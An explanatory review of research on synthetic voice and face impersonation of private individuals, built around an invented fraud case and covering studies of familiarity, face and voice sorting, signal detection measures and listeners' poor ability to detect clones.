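# Synthetic impersonation of private individuals: familiarity, recognition and detection

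## Who is impersonated, who is deceived, and what has to be noticed

Synthetic impersonation is the use of artificial speech, images or video to pass for a particular real person. Such an imitation is called a clone. The best-known cases involve famous people. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) opens with this case. A clone can also imitate a private individual, someone whose face and voice are known mainly to family, friends, colleagues and acquaintances. Most people who come across such a clone have never met the person, but that may not be why they fail to detect it.

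An invented case helps to separate the parts of that idea. Somebody who wants to harm Denise, a primary school secretary, makes a ten-second clip in her cloned voice: "It's Denise. I've put the trip money in my own account. Move the rest across today and don't tell anyone." The sender sends it as a voice message to her husband and to the colleague who keeps the school's accounts. The sender also plays it to the bank's telephone line, where software checks callers' voices, and posts it under Denise's name on a town discussion page, where several thousand people who have never met her hear it.

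### The person imitated and the person deceived

Denise is the person imitated, and her husband, the colleague, the bank and the readers of the town page are deceived. Either side can suffer the loss. Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University writing for the British security-research centre CREST, sorts the harmful uses of cloned speech into disinforming, defaming and defrauding. Fraud usually takes money from the listener, while defamation mainly harms the person whose voice is cloned. McVean argues that defamation can hurt ordinary people more than celebrities, because a shop assistant and a celebrity might both lose their jobs over a fake racist remark, but only the shop assistant would lose their sole income.

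The bank's case is hard to classify. If its software accepts the clip, the bank is deceived, but the money belongs to Denise and no person has misjudged her voice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among the documented criminal uses, alongside posing as a loved one and attacking people's reputations. It adds that systematic data on how often these uses occur are scarce.

### What each listener knows of her voice

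Denise's husband has heard her sleepy, cross, hoarse with a cold and on bad phone lines. He has personal familiarity with her voice, meaning knowledge of a face or voice gained through long and varied contact with the person. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025), in *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain*, cite evidence that more extensive and more varied exposure to a voice goes with a more robust mental representation of it. The colleague has personal familiarity too, but a narrower kind, gained from years of office talk that probably included no shouting or crying.

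Media familiarity is knowledge of a face or voice gained from broadcasts, films or the internet. The readers of the town page have it for newsreaders and film stars, but not for Denise. It is a poor substitute for knowing someone personally. *Shared neural codes for visual and semantic information about familiar faces* cites earlier brain studies in which personally familiar faces produced stronger activity than famous ones in several regions. The type of exposure also differs. *What happens to our representation of identity as familiar faces age?* gives the example of an image search for Paul McCartney, which shows him young and old at once, whereas people see their friends mostly as they look now. Experimenters like to use celebrities because hundreds of participants already know the same faces and voices, but a result about a film star may not apply to a wife.

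The strangers on the town page don't know Denise, so they can't recognise her voice. As Lavan and McGettigan (2023) explain in *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices*, recognition needs a stored representation of the thing to recognise, so there is little point in asking a listener whether an unknown voice is Tom or Dave. A stranger can still judge other things from the clip, such as the speaker's rough age, her accent and whether she seems trustworthy. Experimenters can train people on a new voice in the laboratory, but Lavan and McGettigan report that listeners recognise such voices much less accurately than those of, say, romantic partners.

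The bank has a sample of Denise's voice but none of her husband's memories. It relies on speaker verification, software that decides whether a recording matches an enrolled person's stored voice.

### Her voice, a genuine recording, her request

Someone who hears the clip may face three different questions: whether the voice is Denise's (an identity judgement), whether the recording is real or synthetic (an authenticity judgement), and whether Denise is really the one making the request.

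A "yes" to the identity question doesn't settle whether the recording is genuine or whether the request is Denise's. If the clone is good, her husband will correctly say that it sounds like her, but the recording is still synthetic and the request is still not hers. If the sender instead cut a sentence from a real voice message that Denise left last year, the voice is hers and the recording is genuine, but she is not asking anyone to move money today. A synthetic message can also carry a real request, since some people who have lost the ability to speak use a clone of their former voice. And if Denise rings with a bad cold, her own genuine request may not sound like her.

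Barrington and colleagues tested separately whether listeners mistook voice clones for the people they copied and whether listeners could tell that the clones were artificial. They used a commercial product to clone 220 ordinary Americans from two short recordings of each. In the identity experiment, 304 listeners heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking, without being warned that some voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For two different speakers with similar voices the figure was 11%, so the listeners were not simply saying "same" to everything. Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones.

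A clone can also pass as real speech and yet not sound like its target, as Tang and Groh (2026) point out in *VIPBench*. They collected 124,876 same-or-different judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 celebrities. Listeners answered "different people" 41% of the time when comparing a real recording with a clone of the same speaker, and 31% of the time when comparing two real recordings of one speaker made on different occasions. Much of what made the clones sound wrong was therefore ordinary within-person variability, the amount by which one person's voice (or face) differs from one occasion to another. This variability probably also explains part of the gap between the two studies, because Barrington's speakers all answered a set of prompts through the same web application, while Tang and Groh took their recordings from assorted interviews and podcasts.

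Of Denise's listeners, only her husband and her colleague can make the identity judgement from memory. The bank's software makes it by comparison, and Tang and Groh expect that software of the usual kind would accept many clones, including some that human listeners would hear as another person. The strangers who read the town page have no reference recording to compare, unlike the participants in these experiments. A caption tells them whose voice it is before they press play, so they can only judge authenticity, if it occurs to them to do so. Careful listening can't settle the question about the request, so her husband has to ring Denise.

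### What a clone is and how little it needs

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) distinguishes three techniques. Text-to-speech turns text into speech, whatever the voice. Voice conversion changes one person's speech into the voice of another. Voice cloning in the narrow sense generates speech from a text and a numerical description of a particular speaker's voice. The sender could have made Denise's clip by conversion or by cloning, and either would make it a clone in the broader sense.

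The most common technique for faces is the face swap. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as putting the identity of one face into another picture or video while keeping that picture's pose, expression, lighting and background. Face reenactment instead animates a picture of Denise with somebody else's movements. Image generators can also produce a whole new picture, which is a clone if it shows Denise. If the face belongs to nobody, the picture is synthetic but imitates no one, so the identity question does not arise. Much research on artificial faces concerns faces of this kind, and that research bears only on authenticity judgements.

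Impersonating someone now takes very little source material. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes an openly released model that clones a voice from three seconds of speech, which is shorter than a voicemail greeting. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) presents a voice-cloning model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. According to *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (2026), early face-swapping systems needed separate training for every pair of people, but later ones do not. *MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes a person's facial identity from a handful of photographs, which a school website could supply.

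The need for permission does little to prevent voice cloning either. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) found that four of six popular products failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Testers easily cloned a voice from publicly accessible audio with four of the products, which had no technical check that the speaker had agreed, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

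The system needs three seconds of audio, but that figure doesn't measure how closely the cloned voice resembles the speaker's. Developers often score likeness with speaker-recognition software, and these scores match human hearing only in part. The best of the eleven speech models that Tang and Groh tested accounted for 61% of the explainable variation in listeners' judgements. None of these measures draws on the judgement of someone who knows the speaker well, such as a husband.

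### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose four people each hear 100 clips in Denise's voice, 50 genuine and 50 cloned, and label each one genuine or cloned. A hit is a cloned clip that the listener labels cloned. A false alarm is a genuine clip that the listener labels cloned. Accuracy is the share of the 100 clips that the listener labels correctly. The numbers below are invented.

| Listener | Hits (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (C) | Equal error rate |
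|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "real" | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | total, towards "real" | 50% |
| Trusting | 30 | 10 | 70% | 1.1 | 0.29, towards "real" | 29% |
| Suspicious | 40 | 20 | 70% | 1.1 | −0.29, towards "clone" | 29% |
| Very slow to accuse | 10 | 1 | 59% | 1.2 | 1.45, towards "real" | 27% |

The listener who always answers "real" is right about all 50 genuine clips and wrong about all 50 clones, and so scores 50% without listening. Outside the laboratory, if ten messages in a thousand are clones, the same listener is 99% accurate but catches none of them. The suspicious listener catches eight of the ten but wrongly flags 396 of the 990 genuine messages, and so is only about 60% accurate.

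Accuracy mixes up two things: how well somebody can tell clones from genuine clips, and which answer they lean towards. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, make this complaint about research on lie detection and recommend two measures from signal detection theory in place of percentages. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. Half becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25, and 20% becomes −0.84. The trusting listener has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, so d′ is 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1. The slow accuser has the worst accuracy of the three who listen at all and the highest d′, because this person hears the difference quite well and seldom acts on it. (A rate of exactly zero has no z value, so researchers adjust it slightly. With two equal rates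 d′ is zero whatever the adjustment.)

A d′ of 0 means no ability to tell real from synthetic, and *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* treats 3 as close to perfect. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, ordinary viewers averaged nearly −0.5, meaning they judged real faces to be synthetic more often than they did synthetic faces.

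Response bias is a tendency to give one answer whatever the clip. Its usual measure is

C = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

When clones are the target to detect, a positive C means a bias towards answering "real". Some papers use the opposite sign, so it is safer to check how each paper describes the direction in words. The bias can be large. In the first experiment of *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, viewers identified 62% of real images as real but only 20% of synthetic images as synthetic. With equal numbers of real and synthetic images, about seven in ten answers would be "real".

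The equal error rate comes from software testing. A verification or detection program gives each recording a score, and its operator sets the threshold for letting a recording through. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances (clones that get through) but increases false rejections (genuine recordings that don't). The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equally common. The trusting and suspicious listeners, for example, have the same sensitivity but different thresholds. The trusting listener misses 40% of clones and wrongly accuses 20% of genuine clips, while the suspicious listener misses 20% and wrongly accuses 40%. At a threshold between theirs, both error rates would be 29%, if the usual normal curves hold. A bank would be unlikely to choose that threshold, so *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) also reports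 how much genuine speech a detector rejects when only 1% of fakes may pass.

### The explanation to be tested

The proposed explanation is that private people are exposed because few of those who hear the clone know the original voice. Denise's husband and colleague would notice something off, but they are two listeners among thousands. A film star's audience, by contrast, has been hearing the real voice for years.

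People undisputedly recognise familiar faces and voices far better than strangers', but it is doubtful that this helps them notice a fake. A good clone of Denise may trigger the same recognition that the husband relies on, and his knowledge of her would then help the sender deceive him. McVean expected familiarity to help listeners, but reports preliminary findings from famous voices that it may even make them worse at noticing fakes. An explanation based on familiarity also fits badly with frauds aimed at families. In the fake kidnapping described in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), the criminals used a daughter's cloned voice and chose a listener who knew it very well.

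If knowing Denise helps in detecting clones of her voice, her husband's d′ for clips of her should be higher than a stranger's. A higher hit rate alone would not show this, because a husband who has just read about voice scams may call every clip a clone, which raises his false alarms as well as his hits. The comparison also has to use judgements of whether the voice is real, since he would be better than any stranger at identifying whose voice it is.

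## How much better people recognise faces and voices they know

Psychologists have mostly used genuine photographs and recordings to measure the advantage of knowing a face or voice. In their best-known experiment, reported in *Variability in photos of the same face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) gave 20 British students a shuffled pack of 40 small black-and-white photographs and asked them to sort the pictures by person. The students could make as many piles as they liked and had no time limit, but they weren't told how many people were in the pack.

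Researchers asked 20 students to sort 40 photographs into piles, one for each person shown. The photographs were of two Dutch celebrities whom the students did not know. For each celebrity, the researchers had used the first 20 pictures from an internet search that were large enough, roughly front-on and unobstructed. The students made a median of 7.5 piles, with a range of three to sixteen, so none of them found the right answer of two. When 20 Dutch people who knew both celebrities sorted the same photographs, they made a median of two piles, and almost all of them placed every photograph correctly.

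### What a stranger sees in forty photographs

A student sorting such a pack of photos might find a woman laughing in bright light, then a woman with her mouth closed and a shadow across one cheek. The nose looks broader in the second photo, which could be because of the camera or because it shows a different woman. Jenkins and colleagues list three sources of variation that are mixed together in any photograph: the face itself moves and ages, the lighting changes, and cameras differ. Someone who doesn't know the face cannot tell which differences belong to it. Differences between two photos are easier to find than proof that they show the same person, so the student starts another pile.

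Almost all the mistakes therefore came from students splitting each woman into several people. On average, students put a picture of one woman into the other's pile less than once each, and the Dutch participants made that mistake about as rarely. Researchers distinguish "telling people together" (seeing that different pictures show one person) from "telling people apart". In this task, knowing the faces helped with telling people together but made hardly any difference to telling them apart.

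People seldom discover these errors. Someone who fails to recognise a person they met last week assumes the person is new to them. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that this is one reason researchers took so long to notice how much a single face varies.

The result has held up well. Andrews and Burton (2013), in *The Role of Within-Person Variability in Forming Stable Face Representations*, again got 7.5 piles from people sorting unfamiliar faces. Ali and Chien (2025), in *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments*, repeated the task with 73 adults in Taiwan, using two Taiwanese and two Pakistani celebrities. Taiwanese and Pakistani participants each made fewer piles for the celebrities from their own country, while participants from other countries showed no such difference. (The first two groups always sorted the unfamiliar set first, so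 practice may account for a little of their improvement.)

However, strangers sort the pack almost perfectly when experimenters tell them beforehand that it contains two people, as Bindemann and Hole (2020) report in their review of this research, *Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance*. So the pictures do contain enough information for strangers to group them, but strangers lack a reason to believe that such different pictures could show one person. Dutch viewers already have that reason, and telling strangers the number of people can substitute for it.

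### Comparing a face with a document

Staff at passport desks and shop tills have the same problem when they must decide whether a document shows the stranger holding it, a task psychologists call unfamiliar face matching. Even with only two faces to compare, rather than a set to sort, people get up to 20% of pairs wrong when both photographs are sharp, front-facing and evenly lit, according to *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*. They do worse when the photographs were taken several months apart or the image quality is poor. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* puts the average person's error rate at 10–30%, depending on the test. Individual accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to little better than guessing.

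Years of experience as a passport officer don't seem to make people much better at matching faces. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare photographs with people who were physically present. The officers wrongly accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. They were no more accurate than a group of students, and on a standard matching test they did no better than the general population. A few officers were very good, but neither length of service nor training predicted which ones.

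Passport offices also use software that searches stored photographs and lists possible matches to an applicant. A person then makes the final decision. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, untrained participants got more than half of these decisions wrong. Passport officers who checked an average of 60 of these lists a day did no better.

Some people are much better than others at matching unfamiliar faces. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared students with forensic face examiners and with seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. On a difficult test with pairs of pictures, the students were right 82% of the time, the examiners 90% and the super-recognisers 97%. When they chose from lists of candidates, the figures were 46%, 69% and 76%. Still, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors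 on human–AI teaming*, from January 2026, reports that error rates of 10–20% are common in good conditions, even among people who match faces for a living.

These percentages come from tests in which mismatches are fairly frequent. At a real checkpoint almost everyone carries their own document, and the rarity of mismatches affects how people answer. In *You shall not pass*, Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) showed 91 students 140 faces, each beside an identity card. The card showed a different person in 80%, 50% or 20% of cases, depending on the student's group. When impostors were rarer, students missed a larger share of them and accepted a larger share of the genuine cards. Sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups, but response bias did. Students who seldom saw an impostor needed more evidence before they would reject a card. In two further experiments,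 which used photographs taken at least six months or a year apart, rarity reduced both the students' willingness to reject a card and their ability to tell the faces apart.

Ali and Chien cite an earlier experiment in which viewers of low-quality surveillance video recognised people they were familiar with better than people they rarely had contact with.

### Sorting voices

Lavan, Burston and Garrido (2019), in *How many voices did you hear?*, adapted the card task for voices. Participants sorted 30 sound clips, each about three seconds long, into groups on a slide, one for each speaker they thought they heard. They could replay the clips as often as they liked. The clips came from two characters in the television series *Orange Is the New Black*, 15 from each. Every clip of a character came from a different scene, so her mood, way of speaking and surroundings varied as they would in ordinary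 life. Of the 138 participants in the final analysis, 68 had watched more than one season and 70 had never seen an episode.

The researchers ran three versions, each with a different pair from the same three characters. Viewers of the series made a median of three groups in every version. Non-viewers made medians of four, seven and nine groups, although the difference from viewers was not statistically significant in the version where non-viewers made four.

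| Version | Median groups, viewers | Median groups, non-viewers | Chance that two clips of one speaker end up together, viewers | The same chance, non-viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 88% | 64% |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 93% | 46% |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 81% | 18% |

Both viewers and non-viewers rarely grouped clips of different speakers together. Even in the third version, the chance of this was only 4% for non-viewers and 2% for viewers. As with faces, then, people who didn't know the speakers could tell them apart but failed to match clips of the same speaker.

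Fans of a television series know its voices only from the media. *Sorting Through the Impact of Familiarity when Processing Vocal Identity* describes an experiment in which listeners sorted clips of three speakers, whom some of the listeners knew personally. Familiarity helped listeners group one speaker's varied clips and separate similar clips of different speakers. The second benefit was barely visible in the television experiment, perhaps because its characters were easy to tell apart.

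Some of the advantage of knowing a voice could come from knowing the accent. Njie, Lavan and McGettigan (2022) tested this in *Talker and accent familiarity yield advantages for voice identity perception*, using clips from *Derry Girls*, a series whose characters speak with a Northern Irish accent. Their listeners differed in whether they knew the series and in how used they were to the accent. Both kinds of familiarity helped them sort the clips by speaker, but knowing the speakers gave a larger and more consistent advantage. Someone from Denise's town who had never met her would have only the smaller advantage of knowing her accent.

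### A partner's voice

Most of these listeners knew the voices from a screen, and some psychologists suspected that such experiments underestimate how well people can recognise voices. Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan therefore recorded 16 couples who had been together for at least six months and spoke to each other for about 35 hours a week on average (*Highly accurate and robust identity perception from personally familiar voices*, 2022). A week or two later, the partners took listening tests online, each alone, and 31 of the 32 finished.

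First the participants learned a new voice, "Anna" or "Adam". They listened to clips and then practised for a few minutes, with feedback on each answer, until they recognised about 81% of the clips correctly. Next they heard 60 very short sounds such as "um" and "mm", lasting about 0.6 seconds on average. The sounds came from their partner, the newly learned speaker and a third person whom they had heard only once. Participants had to say who made each sound, so guessing would have been right a third of the time.

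In another test, the same three people spoke whole sentences. The researchers made some recordings sound more masculine or more feminine by changing the pitch and the apparent length of the vocal tract, the passage from the vocal cords to the lips. The larger change moved the pitch by four semitones, the distance from C to E on a piano.

| What the listener heard | Partner | Newly learned voice | Voice heard once |
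|---|---|---|---|
| "Um" and similar sounds | 91.3% | 64.4% | 47.2% |
| Sentences, unaltered | 98.9% | 71.3% | 45.4% |
| Sentences, smaller change | 87.1% | 56.0% | 50.9% |
| Sentences, larger change | 62.2% | 48.3% | 52.6% |

People can identify their partner from a half-second "um". To test whether the partners simply had distinctive voices, the researchers played the same recordings to people who had never met them. After brief training, these listeners identified the partners' "ums" only 62.7% of the time, about as often as they identified the other voice they had been trained to recognise.

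The conditions were favourable, though, because participants knew that their partner was one of three possible speakers and the recordings were clean. Personal familiarity also didn't help in the last test, where participants had to pick out a colour and a number from a sentence spoken over a babble of other voices. They managed this 79% of the time whether the speaker was their partner or a stranger. Several earlier experiments had found that familiar voices are easier to understand in noise, and the researchers could not say for certain why their experiment did not.

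In a 2025 study that used the same idea, Kanber and colleagues scanned the brains of 26 people while they identified three voices: a friend's or partner's, one they had learned in the laboratory, and one they had only just met. Participants recognised the friend or partner 98.9% of the time, the learned voice 87.6% and the new voice 85.4%. Just before the scan, they had recognised the learned voice 96% of the time. Clips they hadn't heard before, a new competing speaker and scanner noise made the learned voice harder to recognise, but hardly affected recognition of the friend or partner.

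The researchers also compared the patterns of brain activity that different clips of the same person produced. In brain areas that respond to voices, faces and people, the patterns differed more between clips of the friend than between clips of either other speaker, even after the researchers allowed for acoustic differences between the clips. They had expected the friend's clips to produce the most similar patterns, as though the brain attached the same label to each. They conclude that the brain stores more detail about how a familiar voice varies, probably alongside some general pattern of the voice. The experiment can't show what that detail consists of. A friend's clip may also prompt thoughts about the friend's mood or intentions, which would also vary between clips.

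### Where voices are weaker than faces

Denise's husband would do well in either study, but most people who know her know her less well than he does. Kanber and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that people are well short of perfect at recognising voices they know only slightly, and do worse than with faces in broadly comparable tasks. The sorting experiments fit this, since fans of the television series typically sorted the voice clips into one group too many, while the Dutch viewers sorted the photos into exactly two piles, the correct number. The comparison is loose because the tasks used different people with different degrees of fame. Sounds are also harder to compare than pictures on a table, because listeners have to play them one after another and remember them, so Lavan and her co-authors used 30 clips instead of 40.

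Voices are harder to recognise from short clips. Lavan and McGettigan cite experiments in which listeners identified famous voices more accurately from longer recordings. A partner may recognise a voice from an "um", but an acquaintance needs to hear more. A ten-second voice message is long by the standards of these experiments.

Speakers can also deliberately disguise their voices, which generally makes familiar voices harder to recognise. Lavan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which listeners could not accurately recognise people they knew when those people spoke in falsetto. People have no equally easy everyday way to disguise their faces.

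Finally, people may know a voice from only one kind of situation. Kanber and her co-authors describe an experiment with university lecturers and their students. The students were better than people who had never heard the lecturers at judging whether two sounds came from the same lecturer. But when they had to match speech with laughter, their accuracy fell by as much as the strangers' did, because they knew how their lecturers sounded when teaching but had little idea how they laughed. The colleague who keeps the accounts at Denise's school may have similar trouble if she has only heard Denise being calm and polite.

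### Learning how one person varies

This agrees with the leading account of familiarity, which is that knowing a face means knowing how that particular face can vary. Jenkins and colleagues propose this for faces, and voice researchers have adopted much the same idea. In rough outline, someone sees a new colleague in different moods and lighting and with different haircuts, and knows each time from the name or the setting that it is the same person. Over many meetings, the viewer learns which features stay constant and how far the others can shift. The viewer can then recognise the colleague in a picture unlike any earlier one, as long as it falls within that range.

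Experiments on learning faces provide evidence that variety matters. In one that Bindemann and Hole describe, people had to find a target person among 30 faces. They succeeded about half the time with one photograph of the target and about 90% of the time with six. When other researchers kept the number of photographs constant, people learned a face better from pictures in which its weight, age, hairstyle and make-up varied than from pictures in which they didn't. People who had seen somebody at 20 and at 60 also recognised them better at 40 than people who had seen them at only one of those ages.

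Improvements with one face did not carry over to others. Bindemann and Hole's explanation is that each person's face varies in its own way, so learning how one face varies helps little with recognising another. This would also explain the passport officers' results, since an officer may see thousands of faces but sees each only once or twice and never learns how any of them varies.

How the brain stores this knowledge is less clear. One proposal is that it keeps an average. Blending many photographs of a person into one cancels out shadows and passing expressions, leaving a fairly stable image. Face recognition software does better with such averages than with single photographs. In *Familiarity and Voice Representation*, Fontaine, Love and Latinus (2017) tried the same thing with voices by blending different vowels from one speaker. According to Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan's summary of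 the study, listeners identified celebrities more easily from averages than from single utterances, but averages didn't help with voices they had just learned in the laboratory.

A stored average can't fully explain how people recognise familiar voices, because it discards the information about variation that familiar listeners seem to use. If Denise's husband had stored only her average voice, he should have trouble recognising her when she is hoarse. The brain scans are also evidence against an average alone, since the responses to a friend's voice preserved more of the differences between clips.

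Strangers have nothing stored about the person. On this account, they have to rely on surface features, such as pitch and tone in a voice or shape and shading in a photograph, and treat a large difference as a sign of a different person. This works well enough when two voice samples were recorded on the same day with the same microphone, but it goes wrong when the same person sounds tired in one clip and excited in the other.

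### One process or two

Researchers disagree about whether people use different mental processes for strangers and friends. A long tradition holds that they do, and for faces, Ali and Chien trace it to an influential model by Vicki Bruce and Andrew Young, which gives familiar and unfamiliar faces separate routes. They also cite an experiment by Ahmed Megreya and Mike Burton. If people used the same process for both kinds of face, those who are good with one kind should be good with the other. Megreya and Burton found a strong correlation only when they turned the familiar faces upside down, which suggests that people normally process a familiar face in a way that inversion prevents.

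The evidence that people process familiar and unfamiliar voices separately comes largely from patients with brain injuries. Some can tell whether two unknown speakers are the same person but no longer recognise voices they used to know, and others have the opposite problem. This pattern suggests two separate processes, but Lavan and McGettigan point out that the patients did different tasks for the two kinds of voice. They compared two clips when the voices were unfamiliar and named the speaker in a single clip when the voices were familiar. The injuries may therefore have damaged comparing or naming, whoever was speaking. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to give the same task to people who know the voices and people who don't.

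Lavan, Kreitewolf and colleagues (2021), in *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information*, used clips of two characters from *Breaking Bad* to test whether people depend more on surface sound when they don't know a voice. In the first experiment, 59 people who had watched the series and 62 who had not listened to pairs of clips and said whether one person or two had been speaking. The researchers measured how similar the clips in each pair were acoustically and found that this similarity influenced both groups' answers to the same extent. In the second experiment, they reanalysed results from a sorting task with the same clips and found that the groups differed in how they used the sound.

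How friends and strangers listen to a voice seems to depend on what the task allows, so they probably don't always listen differently. Someone who hears two clips in quick succession and has to answer at once may just compare the sounds, even if they know the speaker. Someone who can go back and forth between 30 clips has time to use what they know. Lavan and McGettigan go further and suggest that there is a single process, in which a listener tries to recognise whatever they can, such as a particular person from a familiar voice or "a middle-aged woman from the north" from an unfamiliar one. Their proposal is a way to organise the existing findings, and it doesn't explain Megreya and Burton's result with faces.

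The sorting task also gives some support to the view that the difference is one of degree. Strangers who know that there are two people in the pack do nearly as well as friends, which would be unlikely if they lacked the right process altogether. Ali and Chien also found that people who scored higher on a standard test of face memory made fewer errors when they sorted strangers' faces. General ability therefore matters to some extent, as the super-recognisers also show. But no experiment has found that a stranger's ability can fully substitute for having known somebody for years, and the two sides hardly disagree about this.

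### The range a familiar person accepts

Nearly all of these experiments used genuine photographs and recordings. The main exceptions were the altered sentences that the couples heard and the blended vowels that Fontaine and colleagues made. In all of them, participants judged identity, and their success at that doesn't show that they would notice a clone. People who are good at judging identity may even be worse at noticing one. The Dutch participants did better because they accepted very different pictures as the same woman, and a person who accepts more variation may also accept a good imitation.

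Another experiment by Jenkins and colleagues gives some support to this worry. They showed 20 students 12 photographs of each of 40 British celebrities, with the name on the screen, and asked how good a likeness each photograph was. Students rated only the celebrities they knew. More widely known celebrities received higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.95. The researchers take this to mean that people accept a wider range of images as they get to know a face, although the experiment doesn't rule out that very famous people may also have better pictures on the internet. British passport applications required someone who had known the applicant for at least two years to confirm that the photograph was a true likeness. The researchers conclude that only such a person can judge the likeness, but that almost any photograph will look right to that person.

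By the same reasoning, if a clone of Denise sounds slightly flat, her husband may put it down to tiredness or a bad line. A stranger who compared the clip with one genuine recording might take the difference more seriously.

The experiment with couples suggests that this tolerance has limits. The more the researchers altered the partner's voice, the more often listeners said it belonged to somebody else. Listeners very rarely mistook another speaker for their partner, whether or not that speaker's voice had been altered. Kanber and colleagues conclude that people who know a voice well are also stricter about what falls outside its range. They cite a similar finding for faces. When researchers blended a personally familiar face with a stranger's, viewers found the result familiar only if at least 60% of it came from the person they knew.

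The two findings are compatible if people learn both how someone's voice or face varies and the limits of that variation. Some of the altered recordings implied a vocal tract length that the speaker could not have had, so it is unsurprising that partners rejected them. A clone copies the speaker's own voice and, if it is good, stays within the range that the partner has learned. The couples could choose only between three speakers, so their answers do not show whether they noticed that a clip was artificial.

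## How well strangers tell a clone from the real person

The readers of the town page have never heard Denise speak, so they can't check the clip against memory. They can compare it with a genuine recording of her, if they can find one, or judge it by itself, but strangers are poor at both.

### A clone beside the speaker's own voice

Barrington and colleagues found that the median listener judged a clone and its source to be the same person 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two genuine recordings of the same speaker. Only 27% of listeners accepted every pair of a clone and its source, while 59% accepted every genuine pair they heard. The median was also 100% for two clones of the same speaker, so the software seems to have given each speaker a consistent voice that sometimes differed slightly from the original.

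Listeners were also less likely to answer "same" when the speaker was a woman. Barrington and colleagues suggest that cloning software may learn from too few female voices and so copy them less faithfully. However, their analysis pooled the clones with the genuine pairs, so listeners may also find it harder to match genuine recordings of women.

Tang and Groh got much lower figures with celebrity voices. In each trial, the listener heard a reference recording and then a second recording, and said whether the same person had spoken in both. The recordings lasted about 12 seconds on average. The table's first column of figures gives the result for the median listener, and the second gives the share of all answers.

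| What the listener compared | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues | "Same person", Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts of one genuine recording | not tested | 91% |
| Two genuine recordings of one speaker | 100% | 69% |
| A genuine recording and a clone of the speaker | 83% | 59% |
| Genuine recordings of two different speakers | 11% | 26% |

Listeners thus rejected clones 41% of the time, but they also rejected genuine pairs, where nothing was wrong, 31% of the time.

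Tang and Groh first asked listeners to compare a reference recording of each celebrity with four other genuine recordings, taken from different interviews and podcasts. They then made a clone from each of those four recordings and asked listeners to compare it with the same reference. Each clone therefore kept much of what already set its source recording apart from the reference, such as a different mood or microphone. Cloning raised the share of "different" answers from 31% to 41%. If the effects of cloning and of these existing differences simply add up, about three-quarters of the "different" answers for clones had nothing to do with cloning.

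Comparing voices is therefore a poor way for a stranger to detect a clone. Suppose one of the readers finds a video of Denise at last year's school fair and calls the clip a clone if the two voices sound like different people. At Tang and Groh's rates, this reader would catch 41% of clones but also mislabel 31% of genuine recordings as clones, a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.3. Barrington's listeners would have done better with the same rule, because they hardly ever mistook two recordings of the same person for different people. But a stranger who checks a voice message against an old video will seldom have two recordings as similar as the ones those listeners heard.

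Some clones were much more convincing than others. A majority of listeners answered "different" for 26% of the clone pairs, and for another 16% the vote was tied. The majority answered wrongly for 17% of the genuine pairs. The figures for individual clones are rough, because only about ten people judged each one, compared with about 40 for each genuine pair.

Tang and Groh point out that all their speakers are public figures, so they cannot compare how listeners perceive the voices of public figures and private individuals. Not all their listeners were strangers to the voices. After each trial, listeners could pick the first speaker's name from a list of four, and they picked the right one in about 22% of trials, though some were no doubt guessing. Ten of the 1,290 listeners gave 30% of the answers, so a few people had a large influence on the results. Barrington's experiment is closer to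 Denise's case in who was speaking, because the researchers recruited ordinary people online, although Tang and Groh's is closer in how much the recordings varied.

### A clip with nothing beside it

Most readers of the town page won't look for a second recording, so their situation is closer to Barrington and colleagues' other experiment, in which listeners judged single clips. The listeners first heard two labelled examples each of real and AI-generated voices. The researchers didn't tell them that half the clips were clones. On average, listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the genuine clips, a d′ of about 0.7, which is only slightly better than guessing. About one listener in five did no better than chance with the clones. In earlier experiments with less advanced cloning systems, listeners were 70% to 80% accurate.

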